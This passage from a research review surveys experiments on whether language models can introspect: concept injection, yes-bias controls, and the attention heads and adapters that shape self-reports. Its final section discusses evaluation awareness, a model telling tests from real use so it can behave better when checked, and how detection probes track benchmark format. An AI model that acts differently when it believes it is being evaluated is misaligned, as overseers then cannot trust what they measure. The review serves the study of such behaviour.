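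In Lindsey's experiments, by contrast, models told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence could strengthen their internal representation of aquariums. The instruction named the concept, so the models didn't have to discover which one to strengthen. Models may therefore be able to follow an instruction to represent a named concept without being able to find and control an unnamed state.

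### Unusual prompts mistaken for injected thoughts

Concept injection avoids the problem with input embeddings, because the prompt is identical with and without an injection. But "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

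Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected many real injections and rarely reported one on ordinary control trials, which reproduces Lindsey's pattern. But they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. Since their only choices were "injection" and "nothing unusual", "injection" could have been a sensible answer to a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama's accuracy was then close to chance, and it often wrongly answered that its activations had been manipulated, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

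This undermines the claim that the models can recognise when their activations have been intervened on. The finding that an internal change affects what they report still holds, because real injections don't change the prompt. Self-monitoring isn't ruled out either, since Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own state without knowing whether the prompt or an experimenter had caused it. Conversely, a model that passed the test with three options might have learned only to recognise typical signs of an injection.

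Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection 53.9% of the time, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong answers should be related to the right one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance without identifying its content, and then makes up a plausible answer.

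Lederman and Mahowald also used a stricter test for a bias towards answering yes. Lindsey's control questions had little in common with the injection prompt, so they kept that prompt's framing and asked about other things. At one of Qwen's best settings, an injection made it claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16% of its coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

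Much of the raw detection rate at those layers may therefore come from a yes-bias specific to this kind of prompt. At the layers that passed the test with another model, Qwen still reported injections into itself more often than it agreed to any of the control questions. Lederman and Mahowald take this difference as evidence of introspection. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 9.5%.

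### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters did not detect internal changes. He altered one part of the network's computation while the model worked on a standard benchmark question, then asked whether anything had changed. In the control trials, he asked the same question without altering anything. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC for telling altered from unaltered runs was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A statistical test ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points, which is much stronger evidence of no detection than an ordinary failure to find an effect.

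The activations contained information about whether Ferrara had altered the computation. A linear probe could detect the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model he had fine-tuned to report such changes was right on all 200 test trials, so the measurement method could detect correct reports.

Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every usable trial, so its AUROC was 0.5. However, its confidence in that answer was lower after a real alteration and separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. As in Miao and Ungar's work on confidence, the model's words left out information available inside the network. Asking for a graded judgement recovered a little of it.

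Differences in size could explain why Ferrara's models failed where Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B succeeded. But models with 4 to 12 billion parameters have since succeeded on a task designed for detecting injections, so the task and the type of alteration probably matter too.

### Components that affect the reports

Researchers can study how a report arises by changing parts of the network that might produce it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, an early study of this kind, examined Gemma 3 27B using *features*, patterns of activity that a separately trained approximation of the network picks out. Some features, called gates, push the model towards denying that it detects anything. Injected concepts activate other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

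A model can therefore answer "no" even when it has detected an injection. When the researchers removed the activation direction linked to refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having internal states, which also suppressed correct reports. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that in trials where their models answered "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers reversed this.

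Training on pairs of better and worse responses seems to produce the ability to tell injections from control trials. The pretrained and supervised versions of OLMo-3.1-32B often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and the false-positive rate fell to about zero only after training on response pairs. G. and Lindsey found that OLMo's lower entropy on its own text spread to every chat format at the same stage.

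The reports also depended on answer format and persona. A rigid format ("Detection: Yes/No") suppressed detection of injected thoughts in Gemma 3 27B, but not in Qwen3-235B. Gemma detected them best when it answered as the assistant. When the prompt was a story about an AI, or a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, it reported injected thoughts when there were none.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the model a list of ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". They used only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the injection from its own writing.

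They then looked for the *attention heads* (components that carry information between token positions) behind the answer. In each of three models, they ran the same prompt with and without an injection and swapped the outputs of selected heads between the runs. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported an injection. Copying these heads' outputs from the injected run into the run without an injection produced false reports, and the reverse swap suppressed correct ones.

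One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which word the model chose. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at a second word, the models named the second word in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

The labels were unrelated to the injection, but the choice of labels changed the results considerably. The table compares the digits 0 to 9 in order with the words "one" to "ten" in shuffled order. Each column for runs without an injection is based on only 30 prompts.

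| Model | Correct word named, digits | Correct word named, shuffled words | Correct "none", digits | Correct "none", shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 57.5% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 27.2% | 70.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 39.0% | 93.3% | 50.0% |

When the word labels were shuffled, Llama reported a non-existent injection in nearly three-quarters of the unaltered prompts. A report can therefore depend causally on an internal state and still fail the test of invariance. The accuracy figures also favour the models, because the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

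Zou and colleagues argue that their models do more than detect any anomaly, because random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors produced no more reports than unaltered prompts. The gates therefore cannot be responding only to the size of the change, but they might still respond to concept-like changes in general. That would fit Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models detect an injection without identifying the concept.

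The choice of layer weakens the comparison with other injection studies. The best results came from injecting at the first layer in Llama and Gemma and the fourth in Qwen, with vectors three to six times the size of the original activations. Injecting so early and with such large vectors is close to replacing the input word. Zou and colleagues partly ruled this out by putting the concept word into the visible text without an injection. The models then identified its position at most 11% of the time. But an injected vector doesn't correspond exactly to any real word, so the network may be detecting a garbled input.

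The heads' causal role is evidence that the reports are grounded in internal states, but it is weaker evidence of second-order computation. The heads that select between "none" and a label might do the same for ordinary questions about a list of words, which would make them part of the model's general mechanism for selecting an answer. Testing them on such questions would help settle this.

### A shared cause for choices and reports

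*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, published in October, looks for a common cause of a model's choices and its reports about them. It uses Plunkett and colleagues' random preferences, which Qwen3-32B could describe accurately only late in training. For each of 32 new characters, the researchers trained two small adapters, one built on an earlier version of the model and one on the late version. Both adapters made the right choices, but only the one built on the late version described its preferences correctly.

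For each component of an adapter, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. The two sets of estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate adapters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. The choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate adapters, but they relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Reports are very unlikely to be accurate if they draw on a layer where the preferences aren't stored.

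To check these estimates, the researchers turned on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-14B described its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40. So how accurately a model describes a preference seems to depend on where in the network the preference is located.

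This method could test whether a report shares a cause with the behaviour without anyone needing to understand the report. It can't yet be used to judge an individual model, because the scores of the accurate and inaccurate adapters overlap. All the accurate adapters also used one version of the model and all the inaccurate ones another, so other differences between the versions may have affected the scores. A shared cause satisfies Comșa and Shanahan's standard, but an outsider might still have been able to give the same report.

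### Probes that follow benchmark format

Surface features can also confound measurements of activations, as work on *evaluation awareness* shows. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which would let it behave better when someone is checking. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to separate the activations for benchmark questions from those for real users' messages. But benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, and users' messages rarely do, so a probe could separate the two by layout alone.

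Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separately varied the layout and purpose of prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained in the usual way classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests. It also classified 94.5% of users' messages as tests after another model had rewritten them in benchmark format. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. The probe classified none of the test material in conversational form as tests.

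Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of layout and purpose. It wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and correctly identified all the conversational test material. She concludes that a probe can learn to distinguish testing from ordinary use if layout and purpose vary independently in its training data. However, the probe was trained and tested on examples from the same four sources, so it may have learned to distinguish the sources instead. As a stand-in for conversational tests, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark, which the model may not have processed as tests.
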